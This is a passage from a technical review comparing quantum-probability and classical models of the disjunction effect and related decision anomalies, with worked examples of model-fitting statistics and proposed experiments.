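A player's expectation is a hidden, or latent, variable because the experimenter does not observe it. Wichert and Moreira (2018), in *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?*, examined a broader class of models with such variables. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Their 2016 paper, *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, had argued that no choice of parameters would let a classical network produce the effect. According to Nasu and Maruyama, the 2018 paper showed that networks with latent variables can match the Prisoner's Dilemma rates. But the hidden structure had to become increasingly complex, and no single simple network covered both the known and the unknown conditions.

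If one joint distribution covers all three conditions, and the known rates are its conditional probabilities given each of the opponent's two moves, then the unknown rate is a weighted average of the known rates, however many hidden variables the network contains. A hidden variable can change this only if being told the move changes that variable, or if some uninformed players fall under neither known case. Nasu and Maruyama's model uses the second possibility.

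### Uncertainty that changes the deliberation

Other models let uncertainty affect how people think about their options. *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the four states of the 2009 Markov model. Each state combines a belief about the opponent's move with the player's own intended move. In the new model, a player who knows the opponent's move can change only their intention. A player who doesn't know it can switch between all four states, and tends towards those with higher payoffs and those in which belief and intention match.

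The balance between these two tendencies depends on uncertainty, which Xin and colleagues measure with Shannon entropy. Entropy rises as probability spreads more evenly over more states. It starts at 1 bit for an informed player, who has two equally likely states, and at 2 bits for an uninformed player, who has four. Higher entropy gives more weight to matching belief and intention and less to payoffs. Deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing, so the modeller does not have to choose a decision time.

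This Markov model can produce a disjunction effect because its transition rates differ between conditions. An uninformed player can settle on expecting cooperation and cooperating, a combination in which belief and action are consistent and which also has a high payoff. Xin and colleagues fitted this model and a quantum model of the 2009 type to several published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. In most cases the Markov model had smaller errors and a better score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises free parameters. In two cases the quantum model failed to produce a disjunction effect.

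They also compared flexibility by trying 100 values of each parameter and recording the order of the three defection rates. The quantum model produced four orders, two of which no experiment in their survey had found. Most of the Markov model's parameter combinations gave one of the two orders that experimenters often find. By this measure, the classical model is more restrictive. However, the measure ignores the size of the differences between the rates. Xin and colleagues also designed their model after the effect was well known and fitted it to each experiment separately.

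The model is also "Markov" only in a loose sense. Its rates of change depend on how widely the probabilities are spread. In an ordinary Markov model, that spread reflects only the modeller's uncertainty. Xin and colleagues interpret it as the player's uncertainty, but a player with a definite belief and intention would have none. The probabilities are classical, but the dependence of the rates on them makes the equation nonlinear, which is a second reason the averaging proof does not apply.

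He and Jiang add hesitation as a separate state. Their evidential Markov model uses Dempster–Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it among them. They applied it to the faces experiment, not to the Prisoner's Dilemma. For people who only make the decision, deliberation ends with a weight of 0.33 on attacking, 0.19 on withdrawing and 0.48 on hesitating. The standard rule splits the hesitation weight evenly, which gives an attack rate of 57%. The model gives the same rate for people who classify the face first, so it does not produce the effect under this rule.

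To reproduce the effect, He and Jiang assign an extra 0.19 of the hesitation to attacking, which raises the rate to 66%, close to the observed 69%. They calculate this extra share with an entropy formula, which they chose from seven candidates because it had the smallest error. They add the share to attacking because they argue that hesitant people lean towards it. The formula would also shift the rate for the other type of face by about 9 points, but the five experiments they list show no shift for that type on average. The model therefore doesn't explain why the gap appears for only one type of face.

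*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) provides stronger evidence that uncertainty changes deliberation. Its 72 participants each played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against fictitious opponents, 50 in each of three conditions. Participants defected 80.1% of the time when told their opponent had defected, 69.9% when told their opponent had cooperated, and 64.1% when not told the opponent's move. The paper models both choices and response times with a drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for one action or the other. The starting point represents an initial leaning, and the drift is the average speed at which evidence for defecting builds up.

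The fitted drift towards defection was lower when the opponent's move was unknown than in either condition where it was known. The initial leaning towards cooperation was about as strong when the move was unknown as when the opponent had cooperated, but weaker when the opponent had defected. If the model is right, not knowing the opponent's move changes the course of deliberation as well as its starting point. This would contradict the assumption in Pothos and Busemeyer's proof that the same transition matrix applies in every condition.

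The analysis does not explain why the drift falls. Both drift and starting point could vary between conditions, so the model could also have fitted an inflation effect. Differences in the parameters accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between people in how much their defection rates changed, but this is less impressive than it looks because the researchers estimated the parameters from the same choices.

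### How free the quantum models are

Quantum models have drawn a similar criticism. Moreira and Wichert complained in 2016 that most of them set their parameters from the same experimental outcome they are meant to explain. A small quantum model of the faces experiment, which Tull and Ozawa discuss, shows the problem. It has a free phase θ, the angle between the two interfering amplitudes. The modeller inserts the observed attack rate of 0.69 into the equation and solves for θ, which comes to about 75 degrees, so the model necessarily fits that rate perfectly.

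In two dimensions, however, this model requires the attack rates that follow the two classifications to add up to 1. They add up to 1.04 for the faces in question but only 0.87 for the other type, and Tull and Ozawa note that the model does not fit the second set of data.

Nasu and Maruyama prove that their three groups can reproduce any three rates between 0 and 1 that a standard quantum model generates. This is mimicry in its purest form, and it follows at once from their main theorem. The reverse is not true. Suppose that informed and uninformed players share the same Hamiltonian and decision time, as in the 2009 model. The two known starting states are perpendicular vectors, and the uninformed state is a combination of them. Any such combination has a partner perpendicular to it, and the defection probabilities of the two partners always add up to r_D + r_C. Neither probability can exceed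 1, so

r_U ≥ r_D + r_C − 1

In the businessman example, the two choices of sign gave rates of 0.36 and 1, which average to the known rate of 0.68.

This limit is the same as the lower limit in Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's disjunction law, which the results of the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma and Indiana experiments both violate. A quantum model of this kind therefore cannot match all three rates in either experiment, whatever its phase, Hamiltonian or decision time. This is true even if players differ, because the limit holds for each player and therefore for the group average. Xin and colleagues found the quantum model's fit questionable for both experiments. The four-study average that Pothos and Busemeyer fitted lies within the limit.

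It is therefore wrong to say that this family of quantum models is unlimitedly flexible, but the restriction counts against the models where the Prisoner's Dilemma effect is largest. A modeller can avoid this restriction by changing the Hamiltonian when the opponent's move is unknown. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo in effect did this by switching on belief change only in that condition. But this relaxes the same assumption that the classical rivals relax. For the gamble, the restriction is loose. Given the 1992 rates for known outcomes, a free Hamiltonian allows a rate for the unknown outcome anywhere from 28% to almost 100%, so a good fit is informative only to the extent that something other than the data fixes the Hamiltonian.

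Quantum modellers can reply that their models are simpler. Tull and Ozawa agree that the usual quantum models, in which every question is a simple measurement, tend to be simpler than general classical ones and have fewer parameters. The quantum models also use the same mechanism across several tasks, whereas a separate lookup table for each experiment provides no shared mechanism. In the quantum models, answering one question puts the person in a state in which the answer to the next is not certain, and this can produce order effects, the Linda result and the gap in the faces experiment.

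Some classical models improve on a lookup table. Tull and Ozawa describe one, by Ozawa and Khrennikov, that fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. Each respondent holds an answer about each politician and belongs to one of three types. In the first type, answering about one politician doesn't change the answer about the other. In the second, the other answer becomes the opposite of the one just given, and in the third it becomes the same. The model is easy to understand psychologically, and a respondent's state fully determines their answers. But the starting distribution over the twelve possible states has eleven free parameters, and the poll supplies only six independent frequencies.

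Parsimony is a reason to prefer quantum models in that comparison, but it is a weaker reason for the disjunction effect, because the 2009 model needed different values of μ and γ for the gamble and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model uses the same equations for both tasks, but a modeller who has fitted it to one still cannot predict the rates in the other.

### Measurements that would separate the models

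Experimenters could test the three-group model by asking uninformed players how likely they think the opponent is to defect. If 10% of these players are sure the opponent will cooperate and another 10% are sure the opponent will defect, the model predicts for the 1992 game that the first group will defect 84% of the time, the second 97% and everyone else about 56%. If the unsure players defected about 90% of the time, the model would be wrong.

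Asking players to predict the opponent's move might change their own choice, so a second group should play without being asked. In the three-group model, the answer only reports an expectation, so both groups should defect at the same overall rate. In a quantum model of the 2009 type, naming one move before deliberating removes the interference, so the defection rate in the group that is asked should rise to a weighted average of the two rates found when players know the opponent's move. Croson's players defected more often if they had first predicted the opponent's move, which suggests that the question does affect the choice, as quantum models predict. The same effect is predicted by a Markov model in which questions change the state, and by the ordinary idea that predicting the move makes people think the game through. *How Do the Social Norms and Expectations Influence Individual Behavior*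 (Tesar, 2016) presents a quantum model in which a player's expectation and choice influence each other, and reports that results from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma confirmed the model's predictions, including a numerical one.

Another option is to set expectations directly, for example by telling players that the opponent comes from a group in which 70% defect. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* notes that most studies, including its own, have not varied the degree of uncertainty. Under the three-group model, the defection rate must dip somewhere between the two certain cases. In Xin and colleagues' model, the dip should depend on how uncertain the player is. The three-state model makes no prediction for these conditions, because each one would need its own entry in the table.

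Having the same people choose repeatedly would test whether the uncertainty comes from differences between people, as Nasu and Maruyama propose, or exists within each person, as the quantum model assumes. If expectations are stable, the three-group model predicts that uninformed players will fall into clusters, with most defecting about 56% of the time and a few defecting 84% or 97% of the time. A quantum model with one set of parameters predicts a single cluster.

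The 2026 experiment collected 50 uninformed choices from each participant, enough for a rough version of this test, and its results show that people differ. The researchers measured how far each person's unknown rate fell below the average of their two known rates. The drop averaged 12.5 points among people with moderate concern for others and 3.9 points among the 12 most selfish. Quantum modellers could account for this by giving each person their own μ and γ, but the clusters would then be harder to distinguish from a continuous spread, and 50 choices per person might not be enough.

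## Fitting matched models fairly

Three choice rates are too few to test models that have two or three adjustable parameters. A larger experiment provides more data to fit, so researchers can compare how closely the models fit. Broekaert and colleagues did this for the gamble, using five stakes and three models with nine parameters each. Their quantum model fitted far better than the other two. But most of its advantage came from people who showed no significant disjunction or inflation effect, and much of that advantage was due to a restriction in the Markov model that classical probability does not require.

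### Scoring a fit

Suppose 60 of 100 people accept a gamble. If a model gives each person a probability e of accepting, the probability of this result, called the likelihood, is proportional to e^60 × (1 − e)^40. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. With e as the only parameter, the best value is 0.6. In a model of many conditions, each parameter affects several predictions at once, so the best values are a compromise among the conditions.

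The G statistic measures the misfit that remains:

G = 2 Σ N [o ln(o/e) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − e))]

Here o is an observed proportion, e is the model's prediction and N is the number of people the observed proportion is based on. G is zero when the fit is perfect, and the parameters that minimise G also maximise the likelihood. In the example, a prediction of 0.55 gives a G of 1.0 and a prediction of 0.50 gives 4.0, so doubling the error roughly quadruples G.

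Adding parameters usually lowers G even if they describe nothing real. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore charges for them:

BIC = G + p ln N

where p is the number of parameters. With 822 people, an extra parameter has to lower G by at least 6.7 to improve the BIC. If two models have the same number of parameters, the charge cancels and the one with the lower G wins.

The BIC penalizes every parameter equally, however much it can change a model's predictions. One parameter might be able to move a prediction only between 0.55 and 0.62, while another can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in the range of results they can fit.

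A Bayes factor takes this range into account. It compares the average probability that each model gives the data across all its parameter values, weighted by a prior, which states how plausible each value was before the data were seen. Suppose that 6 of 10 people accept a gamble. Model A fixes the probability of accepting at 0.5 and gives this result a probability of 0.205. Model B allows any probability from 0 to 1, with a prior that makes them all equally plausible. At its best value, 0.6, it gives the result a probability of 0.251, but its average is only 0.091 because its predictions are spread evenly over all eleven possible results. The Bayes factor favours A by 2.3 to 1, although B can fit better.

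The Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. If B allows only values between 0.5 and 0.7, its average rises to 0.234, and the same data now slightly favour B. Readers therefore need to know the priors to judge a Bayes factor.

### The gamble at five stakes

Broekaert and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.90 each. In the imaginary bets, heads won $50, $100, $200, $300 or $400, and tails lost half that amount. Each person made 15 decisions about whether to play again, three at each stake: after a win, after a loss and without knowing the result. They also made ten decisions about a single gamble with no earlier game.

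One block of the session contained the known conditions and the other contained the unknown condition, and each included five of the single gambles. A random half of the participants started with the known block and the rest with the unknown block. The experimenters collected 1,119 complete records and kept the 822 from people who passed an attention check. Of these people, 407 had started with the known block and 415 with the unknown block.

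They then split people by their attitude to risk. The 393 who accepted all ten single gambles formed the less risk-averse group, and the other 429, including people who refused only once, formed the more risk-averse group. The table shows how often each group played, averaged over the five stakes. The averages come from the rates in Broekaert and colleagues' supplement.

| Group and order | People | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
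|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse, known block first | 207 | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| More risk-averse, unknown block first | 222 | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Less risk-averse, known block first | 200 | 67% | 87% | 85% |
| Less risk-averse, unknown block first | 193 | 65% | 81% | 85% |

The clearest result is an inflation effect. More risk-averse people who started with the unknown block played more often in the unknown condition than after a win (p = 0.0002) or a loss (p = 0.000002). Those who started with the known block showed the opposite pattern, a disjunction effect, but the evidence for it is marginal. The p-value for the difference between the unknown and win conditions was 0.045, and it rose to 0.062 after a correction for the many people who played equally often in both. These tests are one-sided, so two-sided p-values would be about twice as large. The less risk-averse group showed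 no significant effect in either direction.

A smaller first experiment, in which 94 people went through all the conditions in random order, showed no disjunction effect at any stake. In both experiments, people tended to play more after a loss than after a win, the reverse of the 1992 result.

Tversky and Shafir had also seen an inflation effect among 87 people who read all three versions on one page. They suggested that these people noticed they would play in either known case, and so played in the unknown case too. This reasoning cannot explain the new inflation effect, which appeared in people who had not yet seen the known cases.

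A change in people's willingness to bet during the session could explain part of both effects. Broekaert and colleagues found that the more risk-averse participants accepted single gambles, which involved no unknown result, more often in the first block than in the second, regardless of which condition came first. If people grew more cautious over time, they would accept gambles more often in the unknown condition than in the known conditions when the unknown condition came first, and less often when it came second.

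Suppose that more risk-averse people play 62% of the time in the first block and 52% in the second, regardless of what they know. The observed averages were 58% in the known conditions and 65% in the unknown condition for the first block, and 55% and 50% for the second. Growing caution alone would therefore produce rates within 4 percentage points of all four averages. It does not fully explain them, because the unknown rate fell by 15 points between blocks and the known rate by only 4. But this explanation does not require interference, and none of the three models that Broekaert and colleagues fitted allows for growing caution.

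### Nine parameters in each model

The Markov and quantum models use the four states of the 2009 models, each combining a belief about the first game with an intention to play or stop. The third model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns the value of playing into a probability. It has no mental states that change over time. The table shows what the parameters do.

| Number and purpose | Markov and quantum models | Logistic model |
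|---|---|---|
| How the value of playing depends on the stake, after a win and after a loss | 4 | 4 |
| How strongly that value affects the choice | 1 (s) | 1 |
| How readily attention switches between winning and losing | 1 (γ) | none |
| How fully people take in news of the result, in each block | 2 (ν and μ) | 2 |
| How thoughts of winning and losing combine in the unknown condition | 1 (κ) | 2 |

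Each model makes 30 predictions for each group, one for each combination of five stakes, three conditions and two orders.

The Markov and quantum models differ most in κ, which describes how earlier experience of wins and losses carries over to the unknown condition. It applies only when the known block comes first. In the Markov model, κ is a weight between 0 and 1, and the starting list of probabilities in the unknown condition is κW + (1 − κ)L, where W and L are the lists for a known win and a known loss. The intensity matrix is the same in every condition, so the averaging proof from 2009 applies:

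r_U = κ r_W + (1 − κ) r_L

The model requires the unknown rate to lie between the two known rates at every stake. When the unknown block comes first, the model starts with a probability of ¼ on each of the four states, which is exactly halfway between the starting lists for a win and a loss. The unknown rate must then be the midpoint of the known rates, whatever the parameter values.

In the quantum model, κ sets the phase between the states for a win and a loss. The starting state in the unknown condition is

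ψ_U = (ψ_W + e^(iκπ) ψ_L)/N

where N keeps the total probability at 1. If people take in the news completely, so that ν = 1, the resulting rate is

r_U = ½(r_W + r_L) + c cos(κπ + φ)

The size c and the angle φ come from the Hamiltonian. Suppose people play 55% of the time after a win and 62% after a loss, c is 0.10 and φ is zero. As κ goes from 0 to 1, the unknown rate moves from 62% to 55% in the Markov model and from 68.5% to 48.5% in the quantum model. Each model uses one parameter, but the quantum parameter can produce an inflation effect, a disjunction effect or neither.

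When the unknown block comes first, the quantum model has no phase to adjust, so the Hamiltonian has to produce the inflation effect. When the unknown block comes second, the phase κ can reverse the sign of the interference, which lets the model accommodate both orders. Among more risk-averse people, the unknown rate was 10 points above the average of the known rates when the unknown block came first and 9 points below it when the block came second. Broekaert and colleagues interpret the phase as an effect of having already thought about wins and losses. But that interpretation doesn't determine whether the phase should raise or lower the rate, and they estimated κ from the same choices.

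### Where the quantum model gains

The table shows the published values of G, where lower is better.

| Group | Logistic | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk-averse | 62.15 | 70.96 | 18.96 |
| More risk-averse | 61.00 | 52.77 | 23.23 |
| **Total** | **123.15** | **123.73** | **42.19** |

With 30 proportions and nine parameters, a correct model would have a G of about 21 in each group if all the answers were independent. The quantum model's G is close to this in both groups, and those of the other two models are far above it. Because the models have the same number of parameters, the quantum model also has the best BIC, by more than 80 points.

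Broekaert and colleagues conclude that at least some decisions require the principles of quantum probability. They say the classical models fail because they cannot produce a disjunction or inflation effect. If so, the quantum model should have had its largest advantage in the more risk-averse group. But its advantage over the Markov model was 30 points there and 52 points in the less risk-averse group, which showed neither effect significantly.

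The Markov model fit poorly because it fixes the rate of playing when the result is unknown at the midpoint of the rates after a known win and a known loss. Less risk-averse people who started with the unknown block played 65% of the time after a win, 81% after a loss and 85% when they did not know the result. The midpoint is 73%, which is 12 points too low. With this restriction, the model's G for this group is at least about 60, even if every other part fits perfectly.

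Classical probability allows the unknown rate to fall anywhere between the two known rates, not just at the midpoint. A person who doesn't know the result may think mostly about losing, and then the unknown rate should be close to the rate after a loss. A calculation from the observed rates gives the lowest G that any model could reach if its only constraint were to keep each unknown rate between the corresponding known rates.

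| Group | Lowest possible G under the weighted average | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk-averse | 5 | 71 | 19 |
| More risk-averse | 28 | 53 | 23 |

In the less risk-averse group, the weighted average accounts for very little of the Markov model's misfit. A free weight for when the unknown block comes first would add one parameter and about 6 points to the model's BIC, but could remove most of a 60-point penalty. It is unclear whether the improved model would beat the quantum one, because it would still have to fit the other 25 proportions with few parameters.

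The quantum model has better support in the more risk-averse group. No model that obeys the weighted average can have a G below about 28 there, even with a separate parameter for almost every rate, while the quantum model reaches 23 with nine parameters. Breaking the average does improve the quantum model's fit in this group, and no Markov model with the same intensity matrix in every condition could fit as well.

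This gain comes from the inflation effect, not the disjunction effect. Broekaert and colleagues list every rate their models predict, so G can be calculated separately for the two orders. Among more risk-averse people, those who started with the known block showed the marginal disjunction effect, and for them G is about 10 for the Markov model and 11 for the quantum model. For those who started with the unknown block, G is about 43 for the Markov model and 14 for the quantum model. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the quantum model as an explanation of the disjunction effect. Growing caution would explain part of the inflation effect.

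### Limits on both sides

The quantum model is not more flexible in every respect. With no switching of attention (γ = 0), its probability of playing is

p(play) = ½ + [δ/(1 + δ²)] sin²(½π√(1 + δ²))

where δ is the strength of the pull towards playing. This can never exceed 0.917, however attractive the gamble is, because the model stops at a decision time of π/2. The limit matters for the 122 less risk-averse people whose answers never depended on what they knew about the first game. They played about 96% of the time. The quantum model predicts 91.7% at every stake and has a G of 57.6 for these people, compared with 4.9 for the logistic model.

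These people form one of 14 subgroups. Broekaert and colleagues sorted participants by their attitude to risk and pattern of answers, then fitted the models to each subgroup separately. The quantum model had the lowest total G, at 555, against 767 for the logistic model and 863 for the Markov model. But the logistic model fitted best in five subgroups, which together contain 434 of the 822 people.

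The quantum model did best in subgroups where people often gave answers that contribute to an inflation or a disjunction effect. Sorting people by their answers made this likely, because people who choose at random will sometimes give such answers, and grouping those people together creates an effect. The subgroup results are therefore weaker evidence for interference than the results for the two main groups.

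A fair comparison also requires fitting each model as well as possible. Broekaert and colleagues started their numerical search from 19,683 (3⁹) combinations of parameter values, but it seems to have missed better fits for the classical models. In the accepted manuscript, the Markov model has a G of 68.10 for less risk-averse people, slightly better than the published 70.96. The manuscript's G totals for all participants are 120.9 for the Markov model and 47.0 for the quantum model.

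The logistic model could have fit much better. In the supplement, the model's predicted unknown rate for less risk-averse people who started with the unknown block equals the rate after a win, but the observed unknown rate was much closer to the rate after a loss. Moving just one weight from one end of its range to the other lowers the model's G for this group from the published 62 to about 33. The quantum model would still fit better, with a G of 19, but by a much smaller margin.

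### Repeated answers and new data

The same people produced all 15 proportions in each order, but the formula for G treats the proportions as if they came from 15 separate groups. Someone who gambles at one stake will probably gamble at the next. In the extreme case where each person gives the same answer at all five stakes, the five answers carry no more information than one, and G is five times too large. The quantum model's lead would then shrink from about 82 points to about 16.

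Repeated answers also have an advantage, because comparing a person's choices with their own earlier ones removes differences between people. The tests for the inflation effect use this comparison, but G does not. The direction of the overall error is therefore hard to know. However, the lead clearly cannot be read as odds. A BIC difference of 82 would normally correspond to odds of more than 10^17 to 1, and these data cannot justify such confidence.

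Broekaert and colleagues also judged the models on the same choices they used to fit them. A test on new data would show how much of the quantum model's success comes from its extra flexibility. They could have fitted the models to four of the stakes and predicted the fifth, or fitted half of the participants and predicted the rest. Predicting a different condition, which is called the generalization criterion, is harder and more informative, and some experiments on judgements over time use it.

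### Plans and final choices

Related data come from people who do not carry out their plans. Barkan and Busemeyer (2003), in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, asked people to plan whether they would take a second gamble after each possible result of the first. The participants then experienced the result and made a final choice. A participant who won learned nothing that the plan for a win had not already assumed, so the final choice should match that plan.

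People often did not follow their plans, which is called dynamic inconsistency. For example, they planned to take the second gamble if they won the first, but refused it after winning. In earlier work with the same kind of task, after a win people became more cautious than they had planned to be, and after a loss they became more willing to take risks.

Barkan and Busemeyer compared two explanations that don't use amplitudes. In one, experiencing the result shifts the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. In the other, it changes how likely they think they are to win the next gamble. The model with the shifting reference point fitted best.

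Quantum modellers later analysed a large set of planned and final choices with a quantum model that becomes a Markov model when one of its parameters is zero. They could therefore use the data to test whether that parameter is needed. This approach also avoids the difficulty that κ plays different roles in two separate models.

The analysis was also hierarchical, meaning that each person had their own parameter values and a further distribution described how these values varied across the group. Several answers from one person therefore helped to estimate that person's values and were not counted as answers from several people. The estimated distribution of the key parameter lay far below zero, which is clear evidence against the Markov special case. But rejecting that special case is a weak test, because it is not evidence against the shifting reference point, which had already explained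 this kind of inconsistency without quantum probability.

Busemeyer, Wang and Shiffrin (2015) therefore made a more useful comparison in *Bayesian model comparison favors quantum over standard decision theory account of dynamic inconsistency*, and the quantum model came out ahead. A Bayesian comparison penalises a model for being able to fit results that did not occur, so this partly answers the complaint that quantum models win because they are flexible. The result still depends on the priors and the chosen competitor, since a quantum model can beat one version of standard decision theory and lose to another.

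More recent work suggests a competing model worth including. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, studied experiments and records from a brokerage. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they took their gains early and kept betting after losses. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan.

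People's plans and final choices may differ without interference because people are evaluating different things at each stage. A plan to stop after losses and continue after gains limits how much a person can lose while leaving a small chance of a large gain, a combination that a single gamble does not offer. When people plan, they can choose the whole sequence for its limited losses, but when they make the final choice, they face only the next gamble. A model built on this idea would be a stronger test of the quantum account than a Markov model in which plans and choices have the same basis.

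### Judgements of probability

Researchers have made similar comparisons for judgements of probability, such as those in the Linda problem. In some classical models, people's underlying probabilities obey the standard rules, but their answers contain random error. Suppose someone's underlying probability is 10% for Linda being a bank teller and 8% for her being a feminist bank teller. If each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this person will rate the second description as more likely about 39% of the time. Error of this kind cannot push that figure above 50%, so a classical model needs further assumptions to explain why most people rate the second description as more likely.

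Researchers can also test combinations of judgements. For any two events A and B, classical probability requires

p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) = 0

Random errors that average zero should cancel when researchers average this sum over many people. A consistent departure from zero would count against the simplest models of this kind, but not against every classical model, because errors can also push answers systematically in one direction.

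*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model called the quantum sequential sampler. The model uses quantum probability to represent a person's underlying belief, and a second process gathers samples over time to turn that belief into an answer. On the largest set of probability judgements then available, it predicted the judgements better than existing Bayesian models did, as well as how far people's answers depart from identities like the one above.

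This is a harder test than fitting three choice rates because the model has to account for many judgements and the relations between them. The rivals are also better than a simple Markov model, since their designers built them to explain the same errors. But the quantum sequential sampler differs from them in both its underlying probabilities and how it produces answers. It produces answers through a classical Markov process, so the improvement could come from the quantum probabilities, the Markov process, or their combination. Fitting a model with classical probabilities and the same Markov process would show how much the quantum probabilities contribute.

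## Predictions that need no fitted parameters

The outcome of a fitted comparison depends on the priors, the range each parameter can cover and how thoroughly the researcher searched for the best values. A few predictions avoid these dependencies because they hold for all parameter values. The 2009 averaging proof gives one such prediction. Data that clearly violate a prediction of this kind rule out every model that shares its assumptions. A match is weaker evidence, because other kinds of models may also satisfy the prediction.

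Each of the three constraints applies to only some classical or quantum models. The weighted-average constraint applies to Markov models that use the same intensity matrix in all conditions. Double stochasticity applies to quantum models in which every answer corresponds to a single mental state. The question-order equality applies to quantum models with any number of states, provided that answering a question collapses the state in the usual way and nothing else changes the state before the next question.

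### Judging a face before choosing an action

Townsend and colleagues (2000) first ran the experiment in which people saw faces and chose to attack or withdraw. They tested each of 138 people for departures from the law of total probability and found significant ones in 38 people for narrow faces and 34 for wide faces, where chance alone would give about 7. Because they published only the test statistics and not the choice rates, Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky repeated the experiment in 2009 with 26 students.

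The students played visitors to a planet with two peoples, the mostly friendly Adoks (good guys) and the mostly hostile Lorks (bad guys). They saw 34 photographs of men, half with narrow faces and thick lips and half with wide faces and thin lips. A narrow face had a 60% chance of being bad, and a wide face had a 60% chance of being good. Attacking was the right action for 70% of bad guys and 30% of good guys. The students were told these tendencies beforehand and got feedback after every trial. In the first six blocks, they categorized each face and chose an action, in varying order. In the seventh block, they did only one of the two for each face.

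A student's own guess about the category adds no information. Attacking a narrow face is rewarded with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 whatever the student calls it, so naming a category should make no difference to an ideal player. It made almost no difference for wide faces, which students attacked 37% of the time after categorizing and 39% when they only chose. For narrow faces the rates were 59% and 69%, and 20 of the 26 students attacked less often after categorizing (p = 0.018).

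Practice might explain part of this gap, because the trials with a single question all came at the end, on the second day. But practice should move students towards the best policy, which is to attack every narrow face and no wide one. In the last block, they attacked narrow faces more, but they also attacked wide faces slightly more. The researchers also saw no steady change over the first six blocks.

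*Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) reports three larger experiments with 721 students in total. The third varied how often the right action earned a reward. The table gives attack rates for the faces that were probably bad. The gap is the attack rate when students only chose an action minus their overall attack rate when they categorized the face first.

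| Experiment | Students | After saying "good" | After saying "bad" | Only chose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 26 | 41% | 63% | 69% | 10 |
| 2016, first | 169 | 41% | 58% | 59% | 4 |
| 2016, second | 286 | 37% | 61% | 60% | 4 |
| 2016, third, 60% reward | 129 | 33% | 66% | 62% | 3 |
| 2016, third, 80% reward | 137 | 26% | 75% | 64% | 0 |

The effect is real but much smaller than it first seemed. In the first two new experiments, the gap averaged 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.3. For faces that were probably good, it averaged 0.8 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

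The most striking result in 2009 was that students who only chose an action attacked more often than students who had just called the face bad. This did not hold up in the new experiments. The excess was one percentage point in the first, and in the others the rate fell between the rates for students who had called the face good and those who had called it bad. A Markov model can match those rates if students who only choose think of the face as bad more often than students who have to name a category. In the second experiment, they would have to think of it as good only 4% of the time, whereas students who categorized it called it good 24% of the time. Wang and Busemeyer object that having to name a category should make people more careful about it, which would push the rates the other way. Their objection is reasonable, but someone who doesn't have to name a category may simply react to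 the type of face.

On some trials in the second and third experiments, the computer told students the category. Simple versions of both models predict that the chance of an attack depends only on the category the student has in mind, not on the face or on who supplied the category. The results contradicted this prediction. In the second experiment, students attacked probably bad faces 61% of the time after calling them bad themselves, and 69% of the time after the computer did. When they called a probably good face bad, they attacked it 53% of the time. Wang and Busemeyer had to relax this assumption in both models before fitting them.

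A classical model can produce the gap if naming a category affects what people do next. In *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models of the interference effect*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues propose a model in which a student forms a category, sometimes reverses it, and then acts. They assume that students reverse less often after calling a probably bad face good. In the told trials of the second experiment, students attacked 69% of the time for "bad" and 40% for "good". At those rates, students who say "bad" attack 61% of the time if they reverse that judgement 28% of the time. If students who only choose reverse both judgements at that same rate, they should attack 58% of the time. If saying "good" aloud stops all reversals of that judgement, students who categorize should attack 56% of the time. This gap of 2 points is about half the observed one.

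Fisher and colleagues found that this model and the quantum model fit the data about equally well, then counted the patterns each could produce. Each of the four gaps (two types of face, where the student either names the category or is told it) can be positive, negative or absent, which makes 81 possible patterns. Both models can produce 27 of them, but the quantum model's predictions are more concentrated on a few, so in that sense it is less flexible. Neither model explains why the gap appears for only one type of face. Both assume this asymmetry, Fisher and colleagues' model in the rate of reversal and the quantum model in the payoffs for attacking.

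### Double stochasticity

Suppose that a quantum model has one state for each category and one for each action. After saying "good", a person has an amplitude of √0.4 for attacking and √0.6 for withdrawing. "Good" and "bad" exclude each other, so their states are perpendicular, and the Schrödinger equation keeps perpendicular states perpendicular. After saying "bad", the amplitudes must therefore be √0.6 and −√0.4, apart from a common phase. Squaring gives these probabilities:

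| | After "good" | After "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Withdraw | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The choice rates form a table with a column for each answer, or each piece of news, and a row for each action. Each column sums to 1 in any model, because the person must choose one of the actions. In this quantum model each row must also sum to 1, which makes the table doubly stochastic. A Markov model doesn't have this constraint, so its attack rates in the two columns could be 0.4 and 0.9, which sum to 1.3. The test is therefore to add the rates of one action across the two columns and check whether the sum is 1.

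| Task | Two rates | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, 1992, told the result | 0.69 + 0.59 | 1.28 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 1992, told the move | 0.97 + 0.84 | 1.81 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Indiana, told the move | 0.91 + 0.84 | 1.75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Croson, predicted the move | 0.67 + 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Probably bad faces, 2009 | 0.41 + 0.63 | 1.04 |
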